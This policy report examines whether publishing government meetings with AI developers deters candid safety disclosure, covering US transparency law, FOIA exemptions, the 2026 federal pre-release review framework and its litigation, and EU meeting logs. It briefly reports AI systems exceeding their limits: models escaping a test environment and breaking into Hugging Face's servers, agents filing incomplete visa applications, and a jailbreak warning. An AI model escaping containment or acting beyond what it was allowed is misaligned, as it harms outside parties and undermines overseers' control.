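# Public disclosure of government meetings with AI developers and its effect on candid safety discussion

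## What is said in these meetings and what disclosure can mean

Pre-deployment engagement is contact between an AI developer and a government body about a model the developer has not yet released. It covers access for testing, test results and the developer's planned safeguards. The companies involved are mainly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They deal mainly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which does similar work for the British government. The meetings are private, and in the United States the framework for the reviews is also secret.

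People disagree about whether government meetings with AI developers should stay private. One side expects publicity to produce a chilling effect, in which people say or write less because they expect their words to become public. This would reduce candor, meaning the volunteering of unfavorable or uncertain technical information beyond what the law requires. The other side fears that privacy makes regulatory capture easier, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public. People tend to merge two questions, whether publicity discourages candor and whether privacy encourages it. Even if publicity led developers to say less about safety problems, privacy might not lead them to say more, because a company can just as easily withhold a bad result in a private meeting.

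### What a developer may bring

Little of what is said in these meetings becomes public, so any list of their contents is partly inferred from what developers know and officials do not. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told *Debatable* that industry has distinct knowledge of the capabilities and risks that emerge in new models, how well evaluations work, and new methods in training and alignment (Chalfant, 2026). In a meeting about one unreleased model, that knowledge would probably take the forms below, illustrated with invented examples.

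| What the developer brings | Example | Outsiders with most use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Early test results | The model finds software flaws better than expected, on a test that staff have run only once | Competitors, and later plaintiffs |
| Weak safeguards | A filter against weapons questions fails in a rarely used language | Attackers |
| Incidents | A model under test reached a computer outside its test environment | Plaintiffs and enforcers |
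| Release plans | The launch date, and which customers get access first | Competitors |

A developer that objects to publication will treat all of these harms as one, but a government has reason to separate them because they affect different people. When a competitor learns a launch date, the firm loses money and hardly anyone else is worse off. When an attacker learns of a filter that still fails, the harm falls on third parties. Lawsuits and penalties hurt the firm too, but the money may go to people the firm injured, and the firm may have deserved the penalty. A developer can therefore be right that disclosure would damage it, but this is very little evidence that disclosure would damage the public.

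Early results are the most useful to officials, who still have time to act on them, but they are also the most likely to be wrong. A developer who expects a provisional number to be reported in the press has a motive to wait until the number is firm before sharing it.

### The parts, timing and audience of disclosure

"Making the meetings public" can mean different things. A rule might require disclosing only that a meeting took place. It might also require a contact log, a public record of who met whom, when and on what subject. A broader rule might add a summary of the discussion, the documents exchanged, and the outcome, such as a delayed release or an extra safeguard. The outcome can also be disclosed without anything that led to it.

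Even the least detailed of these disclosures reveals some information. Competitors can learn from a log entry reading "testing of an unreleased model" that a launch is coming. If the list of attendees includes three specialists in biological weapons, readers can guess the subject, though they would learn far more from a test report.

The timing of disclosure matters as much as its content. Notice before a meeting lets outsiders attend or submit their own evidence. Publication immediately afterwards allows scrutiny while a decision is still open. Delaying publication, say until the developer has repaired a fault or released the model, gives up some of that scrutiny in return for safety. Delay removes most of the risk of disclosing a weak safeguard, because the information loses most of its value to attackers once the safeguard is repaired. It helps much less when a firm fears lawsuits, because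 an admission that the firm knew of a danger is just as damaging in court two years later.

Disclosure rules can also differ in who receives the information. It can go to the public, to a legislature, or to an independent reviewer who checks it and reports only a conclusion. American law already makes some of these distinctions. Neither the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) nor the Government in the Sunshine Act gives an agency authority to withhold information from Congress, and under the Sunshine Act a judge may examine the transcript of a closed meeting in private.

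### What three American laws cover

The Sunshine Act of 1976 opens the meetings of federal agencies headed by a board or commission if the President appoints most of its members with the Senate's consent. About 50 agencies qualify, according to *Government in the Sunshine Act*, an overview by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. The Securities and Exchange Commission is one. Under the statutory text on govinfo, a gathering is a "meeting" only if it includes enough members to act for the agency and their deliberations determine or result in the joint conduct or disposition of agency business. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. ITT World Communications* (1984) that gatherings of members to receive information do not count.

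A commission can close a meeting under ten exemptions, one of which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. To do so, it must ordinarily vote on the record, announce the time, place and subject, explain the closure in writing, and list the people it expects to attend with their affiliations. It must also keep a transcript or recording, or for some exemptions detailed minutes. A closed meeting therefore leaves roughly the information a contact log would contain. Wanting a frank discussion is a weak ground for closing a meeting. ACUS notes that the Act has no general exemption for internal deliberation, because Congress wanted commissioners to deliberate in public. It also notes that in 1989 a federal district court refused to let a body close a meeting to facilitate candid discussion. That case arose under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which has comparable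 exemptions.

FACA, passed in 1972, deals with groups that advise the executive branch. Marchsteiner writes in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that it generally applies to committees that the President or an agency establishes or uses, with at least one member from outside the federal workforce. According to ACUS, such a committee ordinarily has to announce its meetings, open them to the public, accept statements from interested people and let the public inspect its minutes and reports.

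Neither law covers an ordinary pre-deployment meeting. Suppose four CAISI engineers spend an afternoon going through test results with five employees of one developer. The Sunshine Act does not apply, because CAISI sits inside a department under a single Secretary. Nor would it apply if a commission's staff held the meeting, because staff are not commissioners. Even a quorum of commissioners may gather to receive information without triggering the Act. FACA does not apply either. The current rule, in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), excludes groups that assemble to exchange facts or information with officials, groups whose members each give individual advice, and meetings with an individual. Under earlier guidance, which FindLaw reproduces, an "individual" did not have to be a natural person, so a representative could advise on behalf of an organization. The current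 rule no longer contains that guidance, but the exclusion for exchanging facts still covers this meeting.

The result could change if CAISI set up a panel of several developers that met regularly and made collective recommendations, for instance on how to test for dangerous capabilities, because such a panel would look much more like an advisory committee. A private meeting with one firm is subject to lighter rules, even though the firm has the most influence there over what officials hear. Bull criticizes this unevenness in *Rationalizing Transparency Laws*. If open deliberation makes officials accountable, he argues, it is hard to see why the duty to deliberate openly should stop at commissions and advisory committees.

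The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers every executive department, including Commerce, and gives anyone the right to obtain agency records on request unless an exemption applies. Because it covers only records, a warning that an employee gives aloud and nobody writes down can't be requested. This gives both officials and developers a reason to keep brief notes.

### Four FOIA exemptions

FOIA's exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but do not require it (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The Act, as published on govinfo, lets an agency withhold only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. It also requires the agency to release any parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. FOIA alone therefore does not guarantee that a document a developer hands over will stay confidential.

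Exemption 1 covers properly classified information on national defense or foreign policy. It might protect a finding about weapons or cyberattacks but is unlikely to protect a launch date. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, if that statute leaves no discretion over withholding or sets particular criteria for it. A statute passed since the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. The DOE Office of Science gives contractors' proposals as an example of information that Congress has protected this way. Congress could do the same for AI safety reports.

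Companies will think first of FOIA's Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person, including a company. The guide *FOIA Exemptions* describes an older test of confidentiality that depended partly on whether release would impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information. That test reflected the argument that disclosure discourages candor, but courts have since replaced it.

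Exemption 5 protects memoranda within and between agencies that would be privileged in litigation. The best known of these privileges is the deliberative process privilege, which covers opinions and recommendations that precede a decision. It exists partly to encourage "open, frank discussion", according to the Department of Justice's training presentation *Exemption 5*. Agencies must separate out the facts and release them, unless the facts and opinions are inextricably intertwined. An agency could therefore withhold a CAISI engineer's argument that a model needs another month of tests, but it would need another exemption to withhold the scores in the same memo.

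This protection mostly doesn't cover what developers themselves say or write. In *Klamath* (2001), the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 did not cover letters that Native American tribes had sent to the Interior Department. It reasoned that the consultants whose reports courts had typically protected, unlike the tribes, were not communicating in their own interest. Several appeals courts do extend the exemption to outside experts whose input an agency has asked for. *Jobe v. NTSB* (2021) considered whether it also covers representatives of an aircraft's manufacturer or operator who helped investigators understand a helicopter crash in Hawaii, a situation close to AI testing. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington adopted a strict test, holding that the outsider must have no stake in the outcome beyond giving good advice. A company seeking to release its own model would struggle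 to meet that test.

### The argument from candor

The case for privacy depends on several claims, some stronger than others. The first is that developers know things that officials need and cannot easily find out themselves. Hardly anyone disputes this. Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that the expertise needed to govern frontier AI sits almost entirely within the firms that governments would regulate. Even Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, who told Chalfant that AI companies should be subject to regulation and should not write it, wants the government to collect as much information from them as it can. The claim weakens as government testing improves, because officials who can find a flaw themselves depend less on someone volunteering it.

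At least some of this knowledge must also fall outside what the law requires a developer to report. Otherwise the firm can only obey or break the law, and its frankness matters less than the penalty and the chance of being caught.

The argument that disclosure discourages candor assumes that publication harms the firm. That is easy to accept when publication would reveal an unrepaired safeguard, but much harder when it would reveal only that a meeting took place on a given date. Even if the argument justifies withholding documents, it may be a weak reason to withhold a contact log.

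The next claim is that employees foresee the harm from disclosure and say less. This is plausible, and there is related evidence. Bull, who was research director of ACUS when he wrote, argues that officials need "breathing room" to work out policies and settle disagreements, and that open-meeting laws push decisions into back channels. He notes that commissioners widely vote in writing instead of meeting, and that advisory committees make heavy use of exemptions. But his evidence concerns officials and committee members debating policy, and a company deciding whether to mention a defect faces different stakes. People who move a discussion elsewhere are also still having it. Courts have also declined to assume a chilling effect without explanation. The Department of Justice presentation quotes a 2021 appeals ruling that requires an agency to explain both the harm and its link to the specific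 information withheld.

The case for confidential meetings usually assumes, without saying so, that developers do speak candidly in private. Privacy makes it less risky to tell officials about a problem, but developers still need a reason to do so, such as technical help from government specialists, goodwill before a later decision, or fear that the testers will find the fault anyway. The case also depends on the extra frankness being worth more to officials than the scrutiny the public loses, which is a judgment about values as well as facts.

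### The argument from capture

Opponents of secrecy see the same gap in knowledge as a reason for disclosure. If officials learn about a model mainly from its maker, the maker can shape what they believe, and nobody else is present at a private meeting to object. Von Knebel calls this kind of influence "information capture". Firms flood a regulator with complex material or share only a selection of what they have, and a regulator that can't check the information independently comes to depend on them.

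The main study of how capture works in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They count industry influence as capture only when it leads to a policy outcome against the public interest. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, with experts from government, universities and civil society, and showed them a table of ways industry can exert influence. The experts most often picked agenda-setting (15 interviews) and advocacy (13), which includes private meetings and dinners. Nine picked information management, which mostly means withholding important facts. One interviewee said companies respond to official inquiries by "stonewalling or slow-walking" and selectively share examples of responsible practice to suggest that there is less need to intervene.

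If that is typical, firms hold back from officials even in private, which weakens an unstated assumption of the candor argument. But the study is limited evidence for this. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random and contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so every account of what firms do in private comes from outside the firms. They asked about lobbying over laws and policy, at a time when none of the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The findings may not apply to an engineer explaining a failed test to another engineer, whose position differs from a lobbyist's. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had.

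Most of the experts in the study doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to curb industry influence. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings might help slightly. Another cited two American disclosure laws, on lobbying and on foreign agents, as effective and strictly enforced. Disclosure does at least make it possible to measure influence by counting meetings. One interviewee mentioned that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that high-level members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry.

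Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of disclosure in mind. People worried about unequal access want to know who attended meetings and how often, and a log shows that with little effect on frank technical discussion. Selective sharing is harder to address. A log cannot show what a company left out, and a published summary may not either, since it would contain only what the company chose to say. Detecting an omission requires someone with independent access to the model or the developer's records. For this reason, von Knebel emphasizes regulators' own ability to check claims, together with published reasons for accepting or rejecting outside input. Two Peruvian regulators, one for communications and one for energy and mining, already publish such reasons in a table alongside their final decisions.

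### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how much the details of a disclosure rule matter. A developer has found a fault in an unreleased model. If it told the government, it would receive technical help worth $5 million. If the finding became public before the fault was repaired, it would lose $40 million. The developer cares only about money, and an unreported fault will stay hidden unless the law gives inspectors a reason to look.

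| Rule | Result if the firm shares | Result if it stays silent | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting, 5% risk of a leak | $5m − $2m = +$3m | $0 | Shares |
| Immediate publication | $5m − $40m = −$35m | $0 | Withholds |
| Publication after a repair, when the loss is $3m | $5m − $3m = +$2m | $0 | Shares |
| Compulsory sharing with immediate publication; 50% chance of a $100m penalty for silence | $5m − $40m = −$35m | −$50m | Shares |

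In the private meeting, the firm's expected loss is 5% of $40 million, or $2 million, and it would keep sharing until the risk of a leak reached 12.5%. Delayed publication gives the firm less incentive to share than the table suggests, because the finding could also leak before the repair. With a 5% chance of losing $40 million and a 95% chance of losing $3 million, the expected loss is $4.85 million and the gain from sharing shrinks to $150,000. At a 6% leak risk, the firm would keep quiet.

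Legally requiring firms to report reverses the effect of immediate publication, but only if inspectors are good enough at catching firms that stay silent. Silence becomes the worse choice for a firm only when the chance of a penalty exceeds 35%. A legislature also has to specify in advance what firms must report, so the reporting of an odd result that fits no category in the law still depends on the firm's candor.

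Without the $5 million of help, the firm has no reason to speak under any of the voluntary rules. Even in a private meeting, it would face a small risk of a leak and gain nothing in return.

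## The American pre-release review of AI models, 2024 to 2026

American officials began testing unreleased AI models in 2024 under voluntary agreements with two companies, and they published some of their assessments. By August 2026 more companies and agencies were taking part, but the White House had reportedly stopped publication of the assessments and was refusing to release the rules for the reviews. Participation remained officially voluntary. The case offers a rough test of whether publicity had made developers less candid, because some of the same companies kept dealing with the government after publication stopped.

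### Voluntary testing and the halt to public reports

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department unit created during the Biden administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI at the start of President Trump's second term. In May 2026, CAISI announced it would also work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, lists all five companies as having submitted models for security testing before Trump signed the order in June.

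The main account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal article, available in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told the Journal in June that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the new order. They said White House officials also had CAISI take down the May announcement. CAISI continued testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman responded by praising Cairncross, without confirming or denying the instruction.

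The dispute seems to have been about who would control testing. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were upset with him because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Nobody in the article attributed the halt to developers' complaints about publicity. OpenAI had in fact talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power and had just published a policy blueprint asking for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities.

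CAISI was already weak. In April the White House had asked its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the unit has an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan. A testing office this short of money depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it.

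### The executive order of June 2

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" of AI. *New AI Executive Order*, by the lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), recounts that he had withdrawn a previous version weeks earlier, when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing. The earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the period at 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR.

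Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". Officials decide by applying a classified benchmark. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company receives it. The government and the developer can then choose "trusted partners", which get the model before general release to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order forbids officials from treating any of this as a basis for compulsory licensing.

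It also calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of insiders leaking or stealing a model. Cooper and colleagues consider these protections critical for developers worried about spies or public disclosure requests, and advise companies to insist on legal and technical assurances before making a model available. This is some evidence that companies' lawyers take the risk of FOIA requests seriously. But the advice covers everything a developer hands over, including the model itself, so it doesn't show that anyone was withholding bad test results for fear of a records request.

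The program is voluntary, but lawyers writing on Mondaq predicted that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), later filed to obtain the review framework, the bureau relied on an export-control power that it had never used to control access to an AI model. The bureau first let a group of unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

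Axios reports that the directive's controls followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Government and industry had not agreed how severe a jailbreak had to be to cause alarm, and one source told Axios that an agreed scale might have averted the controls. The episode matters for candor because any developer could see from it what might happen once officials learned of a fault. It does not show the government punishing a company for reporting its own fault, since Amazon raised this one.

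In late June OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. After further negotiations it announced a wide release of GPT-5.6, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" about the vetting, for both the country and developers.

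### A framework for invited companies

The order gave officials 60 days to write a framework for the voluntary reviews. On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies went to Washington the next day to go through it. According to the news site Semafor, officials told them that the White House would not publish the text but would hold a public event later that month to promote it. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the details would go only to a select group of companies that might choose to take part.

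Some of the framework's contents leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework applies to closed-source models, which outsiders cannot download, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said the framework did not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would run the reviews, keeping each model in a high-security environment and logging access to it. The company's own employees would reportedly face limits on using the model.

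Officials also reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. By then, a company has already made most of its decisions and may have customers waiting, so candid discussion can achieve less, whatever the disclosure rule.

The White House gave little explanation for keeping the framework private. It declined to comment to Axios and did not answer Semafor's request for its reasons. The official who announced that the framework was complete said that its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. That is a good reason to withhold the tests, but a much weaker one to withhold the procedure for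 submitting a model. Officials did not argue in any of these statements that publishing the framework would make developers less frank.

Officials did not initially need a legal reason to keep the framework secret. The order does not require them to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. They had to justify the secrecy only once someone requested the text under FOIA.

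### Complaints about the secrecy

Smaller companies' most immediate problem was not knowing what they were being asked to join. People in the industry told Semafor that firms that officials had not briefed might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. If so, secrecy about the rules would deprive the government of information those firms might have shared candidly in meetings.

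The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This spares their developers a review, which could help those trying to catch up with the leaders. But Nolan reports that some fear customers will move to closed models that look "government-approved", and that even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit one. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that concern Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. By August 5 officials were considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Small developers without a contact in the administration had to follow these developments through anonymous leaks.

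Critics with opposite views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, argued that safety rules cannot protect people while only the companies have read them. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. She wanted the work done in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

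In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Protect Democracy raised the concern that political donations could affect how the government treated a company's models. It cited Wall Street Journal reporting that Trump took a close personal interest in how much companies gave to his political causes. The letter offers no evidence that a payment has influenced any review, but Protect Democracy fairly objects that the public cannot check. A list of participating companies and their review dates would let reporters compare the reviews with donations without exposing anything about a model's weaknesses.

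### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy sent the same records request to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the review framework's full text, its legal authority, and the companies that were taking part or that officials had invited or considered. It also asked for the terms of participation, the companies and the legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government launched in July to coordinate with industry on finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

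The request did not ask for test results, and Protect Democracy later told the court that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks either. The request asked the agencies for faster processing. ONCD replied on August 17 that limited resources would keep it from responding within 20 days. The science office asked for the request to be sent another way, and the other two agencies did not answer the request for faster processing in time.

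Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to require production of the records by September 30. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the order calls for classifying only the benchmarking, and that officials had already disclosed the framework to private companies. It also argues that delay would do lasting harm because new models were passing through the reviews before outsiders could examine the rules.

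In a joint status report filed on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. It dropped its separate requests for the names of participating companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the parties reached an agreement that month but that the administration still declined to produce key documents.

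The refusal came in a letter dated October 30, along with a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its legal grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI lawsuits, goes through the index. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all, claiming that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

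| Withheld record | Date in 2026 | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The exemption claims for the framework text look the most open to challenge. The government invoked Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". But in August a White House official had referred to the framework as unclassified. Perhaps only part of the text is classified, or officials classified it later. If only part is classified, FOIA would normally require the government to release the rest, unless another exemption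 covers it.

For Exemption 3, which requires a separate secrecy statute, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat information that companies share. That law does not obviously cover a procedure the government wrote itself. Under Exemption 5, the government invoked the privileges for presidential communications, deliberative process and lawyers' advice. The deliberative process privilege is hard to apply to a completed framework that officials had already discussed with the companies it would affect. The presidential privilege may be the stronger claim because it can cover final documents.

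Exemption 5 fits the draft order much better. In the draft, ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, discuss the government's authority to act. Officials have a good case for keeping lawyers' comments on a draft private. But the government also identified this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so withholding it leaves the public without the explanation Protect Democracy requested.

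The government relied on Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, only for the letters about trusted partners. It said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received for national security purposes. Companies usually keep such lists private. Under current law, the government does not have to show that disclosure would make companies less willing to supply information, so its use of the exemption is not evidence either way.

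The index contains no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. On November 6, Bot Mutiny reported that it had found no court ruling on the government's exemption claims in the documents it had reviewed, so the exemptions remain government assertions.

### Secret rules and secret findings

Judging by their descriptions, none of the 30 records is a test result, an account of a failed safeguard or an incident report, partly because Protect Democracy did not ask for any. The government could therefore lose the whole lawsuit without revealing anything a developer had told it about a model's safety. Protecting candid technical discussion is thus a weak reason to withhold these records.

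Withholding the framework from the public mainly disadvantages smaller firms, legislators and researchers. Publishing it might do some harm, because a developer who knew exactly which models it covered could try to design one that fell just outside. But the companies with the most reason to do this have already seen the framework, and the threshold is in the classified benchmark.

Publication could also encourage hesitant developers to share more, provided the published rules reassure them. Before reporting a fault, a company would want to know which officials will see the report and whether it could be obtained through a FOIA request. After June, it would also want to know whether the people running the review may pass the report to the bureau that imposed the export controls. The framework may answer some of these questions, since Axios expected it to cover confidentiality and nondisclosure.

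Whether to publish the trusted partners' names is harder to decide. A list of organizations with early access to a model that is good at hacking would help anyone hoping to steal that access, and it would reveal some of a developer's customers to its competitors. But early access may be a valuable advantage, and businesses that did not receive it cannot find out why. The government could publish its selection criteria immediately and the names after general release, when thieves would have less to gain from early access. A developer might still object to having its customers identified.

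### Plans for incident reporting

In late September executives of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety principles that Trump called "morally binding". On October 4 he created the Super Intelligence Force to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force, which has 120 days to report, until about February 1, 2027.

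Clayton described the task force's plans in a television interview on October 17 (MeriTalk, 2026). A central priority is a process for companies to report incidents quickly and fully, so that they and federal agencies can identify harm and respond together. The task force is considering requiring these reports. Clayton cited an incident during testing in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. He said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems and prevent a repeat.

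He also called for dialogue between government and companies that is "candid and comprehensive", so that officials stay informed without holding back development. In the same interview he said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack. Both positions are reasonable, but a company invited to be candid by the official who may hold it responsible will probably have a lawyer review what it says, even if nothing from the meeting becomes public.

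Compulsory reporting would settle part of this, most easily for events that outsiders can detect, such as strange applications arriving at the State Department. In the remarks MeriTalk reported, Clayton did not say whether incident reports would be public.

### The evidence on candor

The best evidence here against a strong chilling effect is that OpenAI defended CAISI while CAISI was still publishing assessments. If the published assessments had made cooperation painful, OpenAI could easily have kept quiet and let the White House end them. Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to work with CAISI while it was issuing public assessments.

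There are other explanations for this support. OpenAI knew CAISI's staff, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the unit's capacity for sophisticated testing. The likely alternative was review by security agencies, and analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about those agencies delaying a release, so a company could dislike CAISI's reports and still prefer its review. The reports may not have hurt American developers much, since some were about foreign rivals, including a critical 2025 assessment of the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI was also publishing its own findings, and nobody was proposing to publish what a developer's engineers had told it in a meeting, which is the kind of disclosure most likely to silence them.

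OpenAI also published damaging information about itself that summer. In July its models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26 OpenAI released a 37-page technical report explaining why its safeguards had failed. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy cites these reports as a good example of prompt disclosure, and they show that a developer can publicly describe a serious failure in some detail. But the break-in had a victim outside the company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, and the reports don't show whether it would disclose a fault that only its staff knew about.

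The Anthropic episode suggests that developers may fear officials more than the public. The company in the earlier invented example lost $40 million because the public learned of a fault, but Anthropic lost access to its customers because the government learned of one. No promise of confidentiality would have prevented that. Altman concluded from the summer that a company needs to be confident in its "safety claims". A cautious company could respond by testing more thoroughly, or by saying nothing to officials until it is sure.

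No public evidence shows whether privacy has made developers more forthcoming since CAISI's reports stopped in June. CAISI might be able to find out by counting the problems that developers raised before its own testers found them, and comparing the months before and after the reports stopped. It could publish those totals without naming a company or describing a fault.

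## Published meeting lists in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a record of most meetings between its managers and lobbyists, including lobbyists for AI companies. The British government publishes a shorter record that mainly covers ministers. Neither designed its list with safety testing in mind, and both lists mostly omit the technical staff who would hear about a faulty model. The lists can show whether publicity keeps companies away from officials, but they reveal little about what companies admit in meetings.

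### What the Commission has to publish

Until the end of 2024, the duty to publish meetings applied only to Commissioners, their private offices (called cabinets) and the directors-general who run the Commission's departments. They numbered about 400, according to *The European Commission increases transparency*, a notice from The Good Lobby, a nonprofit that campaigns on lobbying. In December 2024 the Commission adopted two decisions that applied from January 1, 2025. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) covers Commissioners and their cabinets. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extends the duty to all staff with management functions, from the Secretary-General down to heads of unit. More than 1,400 officials now have to publish their meetings, according to Kergueno's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026), an analysis for the campaign group Transparency International EU.

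A manager has two weeks to post an online entry with the date and place of the meeting, the manager's name and function, the organization and the subject. The manager must also publish minutes by the same deadline, covering the main points, the positions people expressed and any conclusions. The manager does not publish the names of a company's individual representatives, so a reader could see that a developer had visited but not, for example, that it had brought three specialists in biological weapons.

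The managers' decision assigns the duty to publish meetings by rank and does not mention the AI Office, the part of the Commission's digital department that oversees general-purpose models. The office's directors and heads of unit therefore have to publish their meetings, but the technical staff below them do not. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected to a similar limit in the accompanying ban on meeting unregistered lobbyists and wanted the ban to cover all staff involved in political matters.

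Even managers don't have to publish everything. The duty covers discussions of EU policy or legislation. It exempts meetings that form part of an administrative procedure under EU law, and meetings for submissions that answer the Commission's specific requests for facts, data or expertise. Suppose a head of unit in the AI Office meets Google to discuss how to interpret a rule. She has to publish an entry and minutes. If she asks Google for the results of one safety test and its engineers come to present them, she probably doesn't. (The AI Act has separate confidentiality rules for the reports developers file.)

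This is a sensible place to draw the line if the aim is to expose lobbying without discouraging technical disclosure, but the same meeting can include both. Engineers who present a test result may go on to argue that the test is too strict, and outsiders would have no published entry showing that the meeting took place.

### What the lists showed

Technology companies kept meeting EU officials and legislators after more of their meetings became public. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, analyzed the EU's lobbying register for the first half of 2025, the first six months of the wider duty. They found 146 declared meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. AI regulation and the EU's code of practice for AI were often on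 the agenda. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that AI was the most lobbied topic and that Amazon met Commission officials most often. The industry's annual spending on EU lobbying had risen to €151 million, from €113 million in 2023.

A contact log alone evidently doesn't deter companies that want to influence a law. It might still deter a company that wants to report a fault, because that company has less to gain from the meeting.

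Across all sectors, Kergueno counted 27,523 logged meetings with the Commission between December 2024 and late April 2026, more than in the entire previous five-year term. He attributes the increase largely to the wider disclosure duty, so the increase doesn't show that lobbying itself grew that fast. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* explains that the database lists each organization at a meeting separately, so the total may also count some meetings more than once. Five hundred organizations accounted for 47% of the meetings, and only 16% involved nongovernmental organizations.

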